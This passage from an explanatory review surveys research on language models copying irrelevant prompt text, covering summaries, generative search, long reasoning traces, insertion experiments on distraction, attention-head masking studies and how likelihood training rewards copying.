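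The same experiment also measured copying from an irrelevant part of the prompt, which is measured less often. Lyu and Ke included five sample abstracts with their summaries to demonstrate the style, but the samples were about other papers, so their content didn't belong in the output. The share of generated summaries that had at least one three-word run in common with the samples ranged from 3.8% for gpt-oss to 13.4% for Llama 4, though stock phrases of scientific prose could account for many of those matches. Only 1.05% of Llama 4's summaries, and under 0.3% of each other model's, took more than a tenth of their three-word runs from the samples.

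In at least one DeepSeek-R1 summary, however, every three-word run came from the samples, and the highest figure for Qwen3 was 95%. A very short output could reach such a figure with one stock phrase, but these results are consistent with irrelevant copying being uncommon and occasionally making up the whole output.

### Search answers

A generative search engine retrieves web pages and uses a language model to write an answer that cites them. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 questions to each of four such products in February and March 2023. Paid annotators rated how helpful and informative each answer was on a five-point scale, then checked every citation. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

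When a cited page at least partly supported a statement, the annotators also pasted in the supporting sentences. The researchers compared these sentences with the statement using BLEU, so a higher score means the statement is closer to the wording of the web page.

| Search engine | BLEU with the cited text | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 44.1 | 89.5% | 4.34 |
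| NeevaAI | 30.0 | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 22.3 | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 28.6 | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Of the four search engines, Bing Chat stayed closest to its sources, had the most accurate citations and got the lowest ratings for usefulness. Across the engines, citation precision had a correlation of −0.96 with usefulness and 0.80 with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches the source. The researchers hypothesize that copying makes citations more accurate and answers less useful, because a copied statement almost always matches the page it came from but may have little to do with the question.

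In one of their examples, they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, a question from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Conventional search results were about biological evolution, and Bing Chat copied statements from such pages. Its citations were accurate, but its answer was about the wrong kind of evolution. The engines had related trouble with questions that required combining facts from tables. An engine asked how many Grammys Beyoncé has won without Destiny's Child might find her career total and the group's first award, but no page with the answer. The researchers write that the response in such cases was often "a stilted agglomeration of statements from various sources".

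The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each is based on only four search engines. Without Bing Chat, the correlation between copying and precision becomes negative, at about −0.4. Of the remaining three engines, Perplexity copied least and had the highest precision. Usefulness ratings differ by only 0.28 points between the best and worst engine. Liu and colleagues give examples of irrelevant copying but don't report how often it happens.

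Their choice of questions may also have lowered the amount of copying. When they entered the titles of articles from the how-to site WikiHow, the engines largely copied or paraphrased those articles, so the researchers switched to keywords such as "cut avocado". People whose question matches a page's title may get more copied text than the published averages suggest.

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) tested the link with usefulness more directly by varying the writing while keeping the sources fixed. For each question, GPT-4 wrote an answer made mostly of quotations, then revised it in several ways. A *paraphrased* version reworded the quotations and kept all their information, while an *entailed* version could also drop information and draw conclusions from what was left. Annotators rated how well each version addressed the question, including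 whether it was concise and in a suitable style.

The entailed answers were more useful than the quoted ones for all four types of question. For medical questions and those that required several steps of reasoning, however, rewording alone didn't help, and usefulness rose only when GPT-4 could leave things out and combine what remained. For a question about how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the quoted answer strung together nine quotations. A paraphrase has to keep details such as "You'll put a drop of blood onto a test strip" and the explanation of where the strip goes next.

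For these questions, then, extra content did more harm than copied wording. Citation precision also stayed between 95% and 100% across these versions, so a system that selects its quotations first can cite accurately without copying them into the answer. Bing Chat's citations were also precise in 2023, but its answers copied heavily from its sources.

A more recent audit found little verbatim copying. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about the subjects of 140 Canadian news articles from February 2026, with web search on. They used each company's cheaper models, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their questions were general and did not mention the article or its publisher. GPT-5.2 compared each of the 560 answers with the article. It classed 1.6%, about nine answers, as word-for-word reproduction and another 7.9% as close paraphrase.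 A further 56.8% covered some of the article's own reporting in different words.

These percentages are not comparable with the BLEU scores from 2023, and they probably undercount copying. Bridgman and Owen compared each answer with a single article, so text copied from another outlet's report of the same story would not count. They also categorized whole answers, so one copied sentence in an otherwise original answer might not change its category. They were studying whether AI answers replace journalism, so they did not assess whether the copied passages were relevant. They also tested 407 answers from the companies' most capable models and found no significant difference in how often the answers covered an article's distinctive reporting.

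### Long reasoning

Many current models write out their working, called a *reasoning trace*, before they give a final answer. Researchers have found the heaviest copying in these traces. Fang and colleagues examined traces from seven models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-3.5-Plus, GLM-4.7, QwQ-32B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-9B. They included no OpenAI or Google models, and developers have released stronger models since.

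The test problems came from the benchmark in *GSM-Infinite* (2025). Each is an arithmetic word problem that takes 10 to 20 operations to solve. A program scatters the information needed to solve it through a long text full of other numerical descriptions. The researchers made versions with prompts of 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

With 8,000-token prompts, the three-token overlap between reasoning trace and prompt ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. The overlap rose with prompt length for every model. At 64,000 tokens, it had risen from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude and from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. Much of the copying came in long runs. At the longest prompt length, 52.7% of the ten-token windows in Qwen3.5-9B's traces matched the prompt.

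Traces with a lot of copying usually ended in a wrong answer. The researchers published the most detail for DeepSeek-V3.2 with 64,000-token prompts, where they sorted the traces by ten-token overlap and by the number of operations in the problem. Adding up their counts across all problems gives these totals:

| Ten-token overlap with the prompt | Traces | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
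| Below 0.2 | 208 | 115 | 55% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 721 | 462 | 64% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 105 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.6 and above | 16 | 0 | 0% |

Traces with an overlap below 0.4 averaged around 21,000 tokens, while those with the highest overlap averaged over 58,000. A 58,000-token trace with an overlap of 0.6 contains roughly 35,000 tokens of copied text, or more than half the prompt.

The researchers then looked at which parts of the prompt the model had copied. DeepSeek's correct traces had higher grounding ratios than its incorrect ones, overlapping more with the key evidence and less with the distractor text. The median ratio was also higher for correct answers in five of the six other models.

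Claude Opus 4.5 was the exception. In 94% of its traces at the longest setting, the ten-token overlap was below 0.2, and with so little copying the grounding ratio did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell as overlap rose, but its traces did not get longer. The researchers suggest that the most advanced models may avoid wasting tokens but still make the errors. Alternatively, the researchers may not have measured the model's full reasoning. Some developers give customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, which would contain less copied text. The researchers treat all seven models' traces as open to direct inspection.

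### Does the copying cause the wrong answers?

Fang and colleagues conclude that copying harms performance, but copying and poor performance could be correlated for other reasons, most obviously because hard problems might lead a model both to copy more and to make more mistakes. Their counts offer some support for this. DeepSeek's overlap was 0.4 or higher in about 10% of traces for problems with 10 operations and in 16% for problems with 20.

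The number of operations cannot explain the whole pattern, however, because accuracy also falls sharply with higher overlap among problems of equal length. For problems with 10 operations, DeepSeek was right 67% of the time when the overlap was below 0.4 and 6% of the time when it was higher. With 20 operations, the figures were 53% and 14%. The samples for the longer problems are small, and the 14% is two correct answers out of 14. Problems with the same number of operations may also differ in difficulty, depending on how far apart the conditions are or how closely the filler resembles them.

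In the same counts, DeepSeek did better with an overlap of 0.2 to 0.4 than with one below 0.2, both overall and at six of the seven difficulty levels, so the counts do not support a rule that less copying is better. Some copying is probably useful in this task, because a model has to write down the conditions before it can calculate with them.

Heavy copying was also too rare to explain most of DeepSeek's errors. Of its 461 wrong answers, 352 came from traces with an overlap below 0.4. If traces with an overlap of 0.4 or more had succeeded as often as those below 0.4, overall accuracy would have risen from 56% to 62%. That gain would be worthwhile, but it is about the most that heavy copying could account for in this model, even if copying caused the entire difference between the two groups. The potential gain may be larger for models that copied more, such as Qwen3.5-9B.

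Difficulty with a problem could cause the copying, rather than result from it. A model that cannot find the condition it needs may go back through the prompt and write out more of it. The token limit also strengthens the association between copying and failure, because a model that reaches the limit before answering gets no credit. Most of the high-overlap traces from the two smaller Qwen3.5 models ended this way.

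The researchers describe one such failure from a different benchmark, in which a model had to find the three most frequent words in a long list of nonsense words. It copied the list until it had used all 16,384 available tokens, with an overlap of 97.6%, and never answered. The copied text was relevant, since every word on the list affects the count, but the method failed because copying left no tokens for an answer.

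Models can also waste a token budget without copying. In another of the researchers' examples, a model picked the right option in a multiple-choice question early on. It then went back over the same evidence 15 times, wrote nearly 15,000 tokens and settled on the wrong option. A comparison of only the length and accuracy of traces would show much the same failure here as in the copying case.

The artificial text can also produce chance matches. *GSM-Infinite* lists a lack of variety in its language as a limitation, because it is hard to program many ways of expressing the same relation. If relevant and irrelevant conditions follow the same sentence pattern, a trace that restates a relevant one can match part of an irrelevant one by accident, so ten-token windows give less protection against chance matches. The measured overlap also depends heavily on window length. Claude's three-token overlap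 rose to 29.7%, but its ten-token overlap was almost always below 20%, so much of the rise may reflect short phrases rather than copied passages.

Filler of this kind is also unusually hard to ignore. The sentence about the herring festival is obviously irrelevant to when a lighthouse became electric, but a model may have to work through several numerical conditions before it can tell which ones matter. *GSM-Infinite* notes that irregular values in the filler sometimes confuse models, so some of the errors may come from distraction rather than copying. Copying may be less common with ordinary documents. On LongBench-v2, a benchmark of realistic long documents, the three-token overlap of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was 24.9% with prompts of up to 32,000 tokens, compared with 36.9% on the artificial retrieval tasks of the Ruler benchmark.

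These results come from reasoning traces, which is the biggest limit on what they imply for readers. Copied filler in a trace adds time and expense and may crowd out useful work, but the final answer to one of these problems is a number, so the person who asked might never see the copied text. Final answers are also a different kind of writing, in which copied sentences tend to be better supported. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) looked at final answers to ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that call for long replies. An automatic checker marked sentences the models had written themselves as unsupported 3.2 to 3.7 times as often as sentences they had copied.

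## Experiments that add irrelevant text to the prompt

A hard problem can cause both heavy copying and wrong answers, so comparing different problems can't show whether irrelevant text does harm. In an insertion experiment, researchers ask a model the same question with and without some extra text, keeping the instructions and the decoding rule the same. The question's difficulty then can't explain a change in the answers. Under greedy decoding, a single changed answer shows that the insertion had an effect, but under sampling researchers have to compare averages.

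Inserted text adds a topic, particular words and a sentence pattern to the prompt, and it makes the prompt longer. To find out which of these changes matters, researchers compare the effects of different kinds of inserted text. Some measure the accuracy of the answers, which shows whether the text distracts the model. Others measure how probable the inserted words become as output, which is closer to measuring copying.

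### Lost accuracy

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the model must work out Jessica's age. The added sentence is about how old Claire's father was twenty years ago, which doesn't affect the answer of 24.

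The researchers tested two OpenAI models of the time, Codex and GPT-3.5, on variants of 100 fairly easy problems. Of the problems that a prompting method solved in their original form, at most 18% were still solved with every kind of irrelevant sentence the researchers added. A single failure on any variant counted against a problem, so the loss on a typical variant was smaller. The overlap in wording between the added sentence and the problem affected the results, but the size of the numbers in the sentence made little difference. Telling the models to feel free to ignore irrelevant information helped. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, later controlled the irrelevant material more systematically and found that it affected both the steps a model took and its arithmetic.

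Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, ran a similar test for retrieval-augmented generation. They began by scoring how distracting each irrelevant passage was for a given model. The model received only the question and that passage, with an instruction to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The score is the probability that it fails to do so:

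distracting effect = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

They called passages with a score above 0.8 "hard" and those below 0.2 "weak", then placed one beside the passage that contained the answer. With only the answer passage, seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters answered between 78.5% and 84.1% of the questions correctly. Adding a weak passage lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and adding a hard one lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5. The accuracy of the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with a hard passage.

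One question was which film has the song "On the Road Again". The right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the hard one described a popular but mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B took its answer, *Smokey and the Bandit II*, from the hard passage, even though that passage described the belief as mistaken.

This test would miss the kind of copying in the lighthouse example, because Amiraz and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere. A model that wrote "Honeysuckle Rose" and then copied two sentences about the other film would still be marked correct. The lost accuracy is therefore evidence of distraction, but it doesn't measure how often models copy irrelevant text.

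The same researchers found that the irrelevant passages a search system ranks highest tend to be the most distracting. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) fits this pattern. It repeats an earlier experiment with Llama 2 and MPT, another open model, in which a single distracting document sharply lowered accuracy, but random documents placed next to the question did not. Newer models still have trouble with misleading documents. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash with mixtures that included outdated, irrelevant and fabricated documents. Even with reranking, filtering or structured evidence, the models performed worse than they did with the evidence alone.

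### Words that gain probability by appearing in the prompt

Niu and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL and four Llama models unfinished statements of fact, such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", and recorded the probability of particular next words instead of the models' answers. Then they put a short context in front and measured the probabilities again.

Their main measure is the *logit*, the raw score that a model gives each token before it converts the scores into probabilities. With ℓ(w) for the logit of token w, and the sum running over the whole vocabulary:

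P(w) = e^ℓ(w) ÷ Σ e^ℓ(v)

If one token's logit is 3 higher than another's, the first token is e³, or about 20, times as probable.

The table gives an example of each of three kinds of context, with the average probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B across 15 kinds of fact. Each pair of figures shows the probability without the context, then with it.

| Context | Example | Word from the context | Its probability | Probability of the correct word |
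|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | "On the inside, bananas are white." | white | 0.48% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Ottawa | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random | "Promotion" | Promotion | 0.034% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

Words typically had a probability between 0.001% and 0.1% before they were added to the prompt, and adding them could multiply that probability by 10 to 100. The probability rose in all five models, even when the added text was a single random word that the model had no grammatical or semantic reason to repeat. Niu and colleagues conclude that contextual entrainment is partly mechanical. However, the average probability of an irrelevant or random word remained below 1% in every model after the rise.

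The size of the effect depends partly on what the context means. The fourth kind of context, *counterfactual*, is a false statement about something other than the subject of the question, such as "On the inside, bananas are green". It raised the probability of "green" more than the true statement raised the probability of "white".

Although the related contexts did not contain the answer, on average they made the correct word more probable in all five models. For questions about national currencies, a statement about another country's currency raised the correct word's probability in Llama-3.1-8B from 19% to 51%. In some cases the probability fell, for example from 36% to 28% for questions about which continent a landmark is on.

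The researchers attribute the benefit to the added sentence's topic, since a sentence about Russian can make clear that a question about Argentina concerns languages. The form of the sentence may matter too. In their detailed results for questions about national languages, statements about unrelated kinds of fact raised the correct word's probability from 23% to 56%, as much as related statements did, while a random word lowered it slightly. Perhaps any short statement of fact makes the next sentence more likely to be a plain statement of fact too.

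### Whole sentences

A copied word is rarely a nuisance by itself, so Liu and Chu extended the measurement to sentences. They tested 26 models from seven families. For an inserted sentence s with n tokens and a question q, they calculate:

E(s) = (1 ÷ n) × Σ [log P(sᵢ | s, q, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁) − log P(sᵢ | q, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁)]

The first term has the sentence in the prompt and the second does not. In both cases, a program feeds the sentence to the model as if the model were writing it after the question, and records how probable each successive token was. The result is the average gain per token in natural logarithms. (Context-aware decoding uses a similar comparison to strengthen a passage's influence on the output.)

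Six of the models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, had an average gain of 2.02 on statements of fact, which made each token about 7.5 (e^2.02) times as probable. These factors multiply over a sentence, so a typical sentence of about six tokens, such as "Paris is part of France.", would become about 180,000 (e^(6 × 2.02)) times as probable.

Liu and Chu also let the models answer freely and checked whether the right answer appeared. Their *factual* context is a true statement about a different subject, such as "Paris is part of France" placed before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" Their *counterfactual* context is a false statement about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France."

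| Model | No context | Factual context | Counterfactual context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% |

The fall to 22.4%, Llama's most dramatic result, has little to do with irrelevant text, because a model that answers "France" after reading that Tokyo is part of France has followed its supporting passage. Developers of retrieval systems usually want this. The factual context is the better test because the answer doesn't need it. Adding it lowered the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B by 34.7 percentage points. The exact loss is uncertain, since a later test in the same paper measured this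 model's accuracy with factual contexts at 60.5%.

Accuracy also doesn't measure what kind of error the model made. A wrong answer about Tokyo could be "France", the whole sentence about Paris, or something unrelated. Accuracy can even fall when the context is harmless. When Liu and Chu inserted the model's own earlier answer as context, the instruction-tuned Gemma's accuracy dropped from 80.8% to 53.2%.

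Instruction tuning, in which developers train a model to follow requests, greatly reduced the accuracy lost when a factual context was added. The loss fell from 49.4 points to 6.6 for Gemma and from 34.7 to 6.2 for Llama, and Mistral's loss of 12.9 points disappeared. However, the inserted sentence about Paris still gained about as much probability as it had before tuning. The gain per token went from 2.42 to 2.32 for Gemma, from 2.11 to 2.14 for Llama and from 1.67 to 1.48 for Mistral.

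The effect extends to opinions. Liu and Chu took questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important family is, and put statements before them, such as one expressing a preference for neighbours with the same language and customs. The inserted statement again became more probable, and the models sometimes changed their position on the question.

### Larger models

Liu and Chu found that the gain for the inserted sentence shrinks as models grow. With an opinion statement as the context, it fell from 3.91 per token (about 50-fold) in the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 (about 29-fold) in the one with 32 billion. But the context's effect on sentences that did not appear in it grew with model size. The gain for a supportive answer to the survey question rose from 0.06 per token in the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.27 in the largest.

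Their explanation is that small models respond mostly to the exact words in the context, while larger ones pick up more of its topic and style and apply them to similar sentences. This is plausible, but some of the same pattern could arise because a probability cannot exceed 1, which leaves a token that was already fairly probable little room to gain. Larger models generally predict ordinary text better. If they already give the sentence a higher probability without the context, adding the context may raise that probability by less, even though they are no less likely to repeat the sentence.

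Logits have no such ceiling. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured changes in logits in two older model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, and found that the direction of the trend depends on the context. These are the average gains for the context word in the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models:

| Context | 111 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
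|---|---|---|
| False statement about the subject of the question | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related true statement | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Irrelevant true statement | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 |

The Pythia models showed the same split. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models get better both at repeating patterns from the prompt and at rejecting words that conflict with what they have learned. An irrelevant or random word doesn't conflict with what the model has learned, so only the first ability affects whether the model repeats it.

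They describe the largest models as "twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens", but this refers to the gain in the irrelevant word's logit, not to how often a model would output the word. Although that gain was bigger in the larger models, they still favoured the correct word over the irrelevant one more strongly than the smaller models did. With a random word in the prompt, the correct word's logit was 5.54 higher than the random word's in the smallest model, which makes it about 250 times as probable. In the largest model, the difference was 8.24, or about 3,800 times. With an irrelevant statement in the prompt, the ratio rose from about 28 in the smallest model to about 390 in the largest.

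Liu and Chu found that entrainment to false statements rises slightly with model size, whereas Kukreja and colleagues found that it falls steeply. The two groups used different models, and one scored whole sentences while the other scored a single word, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

### The parts of a model involved

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it in a series of layers. Within a layer, components called *attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens. At position t, a head gives each position j up to t a weight a(t, j), and its output is a weighted sum:

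head output at t = Σ a(t, j) × v(j)

Here v(j) is the information that the head takes from position j, and the weights add up to 1. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the list of numbers for position t. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total.

Earlier research that Niu and colleagues review identified *induction heads*, which complete repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, and A has just occurred again, an induction head gives a high weight to the earlier B and makes B more probable as the next token. For example, if a reply about the Aldwick lighthouse has reached the words "The nearby harbour", which also appear in the passage, an induction head would raise the probability of "hosts", the next word in the passage.

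Contextual entrainment doesn't require repeated text, since "Promotion" becomes more probable even though the question repeats none of the words that came before "Promotion" in the context. Niu and colleagues therefore looked for other heads that might be responsible, which they call *entrainment heads*.

They gave each head of Llama-3.1-8B a switch, or *mask*, that could set its output to zero. A program cannot try every combination of 1,024 switches, so they gave each switch an adjustable probability of being off and let a training procedure change these probabilities in small steps, while the model itself stayed fixed. In simplified form, the procedure minimises:

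loss = logit of the distracting word − logit of the correct word + λ × share of heads switched off

The first two terms favour masks that make the correct word more probable relative to the distracting one. The last term penalises switching off more heads than necessary, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

For questions about capital cities, this procedure selected 36 heads. Without a context, the distracting word ranked about 1,757th on average among the model's possible next tokens. With the context, it rose to about 38th, and switching off the 36 heads lowered it to about 1,290th. In one case, the context stated that the capital of Germany is Moscow, and the question was about Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" were the second and fourth most probable next tokens, and switching off the heads lowered them to 53rd and 68th.

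The mask more than reversed the effect of the context. The correct word's average lead over the distracting word was 10.76 logits without the context, 7.69 with it, and 13.20 with both the context and the mask. The training procedure rewards any widening of this lead, so some of the selected heads may have little to do with copying from the prompt.

Repeated searches for the same kind of fact also selected partly different heads. Across five runs, any two runs shared between 32% and 55% of the heads that either one selected. Chance would give about 3% to 5%, so the searches weren't selecting heads at random, but the model apparently has more than one set of heads whose removal has a similar effect.

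### Relation-specific and shared masks

Niu and colleagues searched for entrainment heads separately for each kind of fact, or *relation*, and selected between 30 and 110 heads each time. They concluded that entrainment heads are specific to the relation. If so, masks would be harder to use as a remedy, because an ordinary document contains many kinds of fact and the user's question could be about any of them.

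Liu and Chu looked for heads that would work more widely. They trained a mask for each of 16 relations, using whole sentences and an added penalty for changing the model's normal predictions. Then they built a shared mask from the heads that at least eight of the 16 masks had switched off, which made up 2% to 4% of each model's heads. The table gives averages for the same six models, with randomly chosen heads as a control.

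| Heads switched off | Gain per token (natural log) | Gain as a factor | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with factual context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 7.5 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random | 2.01 | 7.5 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Relation-specific | 0.05 | 1.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| Shared | 1.11 | 3.0 | 75.2% | 64.5% |

The relation-specific masks removed almost all of the entrainment but lowered accuracy on questions without a context by 6.8 percentage points. The shared masks lowered it by only 2.3 points but left about half of the entrainment, measured on a log scale. A threefold gain per token is still considerable, because it compounds to nearly 800-fold over six tokens.

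The relation-specific masks restored only about half of the accuracy lost to the factual context, which suggests that entrainment was not the main reason for the loss. With the masks in place, the context still lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 62.1%, a loss of 8.6 points compared with 16.8 for the unmasked models. The clearest case is the base version of Gemma. The masks cut its entrainment from 2.42 to 0.56 per token, but its accuracy with a factual context rose only from 7.8% to 9.5%, so something other than a higher probability for the inserted sentence must have caused most of its errors. The shared masks were more useful for the instruction-tuned models. With a factual context, they raised accuracy from 75.6% to 81.0% for Gemma and from 77.7% to 82.2% for Llama.

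Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, compared the two kinds of mask more directly. They used 19 relations and put a true statement about another subject before each question, such as Japan's capital before a question about China's. They trained one mask on a mixture of all the relations and others on a single relation, and every mask switched off 80 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. Their measure of success is *recovery*:

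recovery = increase in the correct word's lead after masking ÷ reduction in its lead caused by the context

A value of 1 means the mask exactly cancels the effect of the inserted statement. The shared mask averaged 1.46 and the relation-specific masks 1.40, while randomly chosen heads had a slightly negative effect. Of the 80 heads in the shared mask, 75 also belonged to at least one relation-specific mask. Masks trained on one relation increased the correct word's lead by 4.72 logits on that relation and by 2.80 on relations of a different type.

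Zheng and Shi conclude that a common set of heads accounts for most of the effect and that each relation also involves some heads of its own. This fits the earlier finding that separate searches select different heads, and it doesn't require a separate mechanism for every kind of fact. They got similar results with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Zheng and Shi's shared mask did better relative to the relation-specific masks than Liu and Chu's did, and its size may be one reason. When Zheng and Shi switched off only the top 20 heads, recovery was 0.21, and with 40 it was 0.72. In Llama-3.1-8B, 2% to 4% of the heads is about 20 to 40. The two groups also built their shared masks differently, one by training on a mixture and the other by counting votes among finished masks.

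The effect on questions without an inserted statement depended on the kind of mask. On a separate set of these questions, the correct word was among the unmasked model's top three choices 82.9% of the time. This rose to 84.1% with the shared mask but fell to an average of 78.5% with the relation-specific masks. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation also selects heads the model needs to recall that kind of fact, whereas a search on a mix of relations favours heads whose masking reduces copying across all of them.

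Recovery values above 1 mean that these masks overshoot, as Niu and colleagues' did. In a less disruptive test, Zheng and Shi replaced the shared heads' outputs at the answer position with their outputs from the same question without the inserted statement. This recovered 60% of the lost lead, so the heads carry some of the statement's influence, but part of the masks' larger effect comes from switching the heads off.

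Zheng and Shi measured recovery only on the three quarters of test cases in which the inserted statement had clearly reduced the correct word's lead. They also limited the answers to single tokens in fixed sentence patterns, so they did not test replies of several sentences.

In a retrieval system, a mask that weakens the influence of every word in the prompt could also make the key evidence harder to use. In all three masking studies, the model had to remember the answer, and the context was there only to mislead it. In retrieval, the answer is usually in the supporting passage, so the model must reuse some words from its context but not others. Zheng and Shi found a hint of this problem in a test where the model had to learn made-up word pairs from the prompt. The shared mask left the share of correct first choices unchanged at 31.6%, but the share of cases with the correct answer among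 the top ten choices fell from 66.9% to 61.0%. Zheng and Shi call for tests on retrieval and long documents.

### From a higher probability to a copied sentence

These experiments show that text becomes more probable as output merely because it is in the prompt. They provide less evidence about how often a model will copy an irrelevant sentence.

Liu and Chu's sentence score mixes two events, starting a copy and continuing one. The program supplies the beginning of the sentence before it scores each later token, so after "Paris is part" the model only has to continue a pattern it has already seen. A total gain of 12.12 over six tokens could mean that the first token gained nothing and the other five gained 2.42 each, making the model much more likely to finish the sentence but no more likely to begin it. Alternatively, most of the gain could come from "Paris", whose probability has plenty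 of room to rise because it is an unlikely way to begin an answer about Tokyo. A separate figure for the first token would distinguish these cases, but the average doesn't.

Where the copying would begin also matters. The word scores and the sentence scores both apply directly after the question, before the model has answered. In the lighthouse reply, the festival sentence comes after a correct answer that the model has copied from the passage. An induction head could continue copying from "1932." to "The nearby harbour", because that text comes next in the passage. Moving the festival sentence to another part of the passage would test this. If the model then stopped copying it, the order of the sentences would be at least partly responsible.

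The inserted contexts are also very short, at one sentence or a single word. A real supporting passage may have hundreds of sentences, all of which could gain probability at once. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, these sentences would compete with one another and with the key evidence, which could make each irrelevant sentence less likely to be copied. But a long passage also has more sentences to copy, and a long reply has more places where copying could start. Experiments with such short contexts can't show which effect is larger.

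Even a large relative increase may leave a sentence improbable. If a six-token sentence had a probability of one in a billion without the context, a 180,000-fold increase would raise it to about one in 5,500. In Niu and colleagues' experiment, the random words had an average probability of 0.35% in Llama-3.1-8B. Sampling would pick a word with that probability about once in 290 attempts, and greedy decoding would never pick it if another token were more probable. The instruction-tuned models are a practical example of the difference between making a word more probable and changing the output, since their answers improved greatly while entrainment stayed almost the same. Other influences on the output, including the reference answers in likelihood training, can outweigh entrainment.

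A direct test would insert a marked irrelevant sentence into the prompt, let the model write freely, and count how often the sentence appears in the output. Lyu and Ke's experiment with scientific summaries came close to this by including samples from unrelated papers in every prompt. Few of the summaries took much of their wording from those samples. Running the same requests without the samples would show how many matches occur by chance, and subtracting that number from the original count would give the amount of copying caused by the irrelevant text.

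## Training models to copy less

As a side effect, instruction tuning made the models in Liu and Chu's experiments less easily distracted. Other researchers have tried to make models copy less, or ignore unhelpful passages, by changing the loss, the training examples or the reward.

### How likelihood training leads to copying

Yang and colleagues trace knowledge regurgitation to the likelihood loss. People who write a reply from a supplied sentence reuse some of its words, so a model can predict much of the reply by assuming it will stick to the sentence's wording. Yang and colleagues call this a way to "cheat" the training objective, because the model lowers its loss without learning how the person fitted the knowledge to the conversation.

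Suppose a person's reply in the training data is "It was converted in 1932." The matching sentence in the lighthouse passage is "It was converted to electric light in 1932." The sentence about the herring festival comes next. Training goes through the reply one token at a time, and here each word and full stop counts as a token.

| Reply so far | Next token in the passage | Next token in the person's reply |
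|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | It | It |
| It | was | was |
| It was | converted | converted |
| It was converted | to | in |
| It was converted in | 1932 | 1932 |
| It was converted in 1932 | . | . |
| It was converted in 1932. | The | (end of reply) |

Following the passage gives the right token at five of the seven steps. A model that always gives the passage's next token a probability of 0.9, and gives the person's token 0.05 where the person departs from the passage, has a total penalty of about 6.5 for this reply. A model that ignores the passage and gives every correct token a probability of 0.1 has a penalty of 16.1, so copying alone removes more than half of the penalty. If the copying model learned to expect the two departures and gave the person's token 0.5 at each, its penalty would fall to 1.9. Training therefore does reward learning when to stop copying, but only two tokens in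 the reply carry any information about when to stop, and people leave their sources at different points.

In use, the model has to continue from its own words. After "It was converted", greedy decoding picks "to", because the model gives it a probability of 0.9. The model then copies "electric light in 1932." from the passage. After the full stop, "The" also has a probability of 0.9, so the model goes on to write about the herring festival, producing output B.

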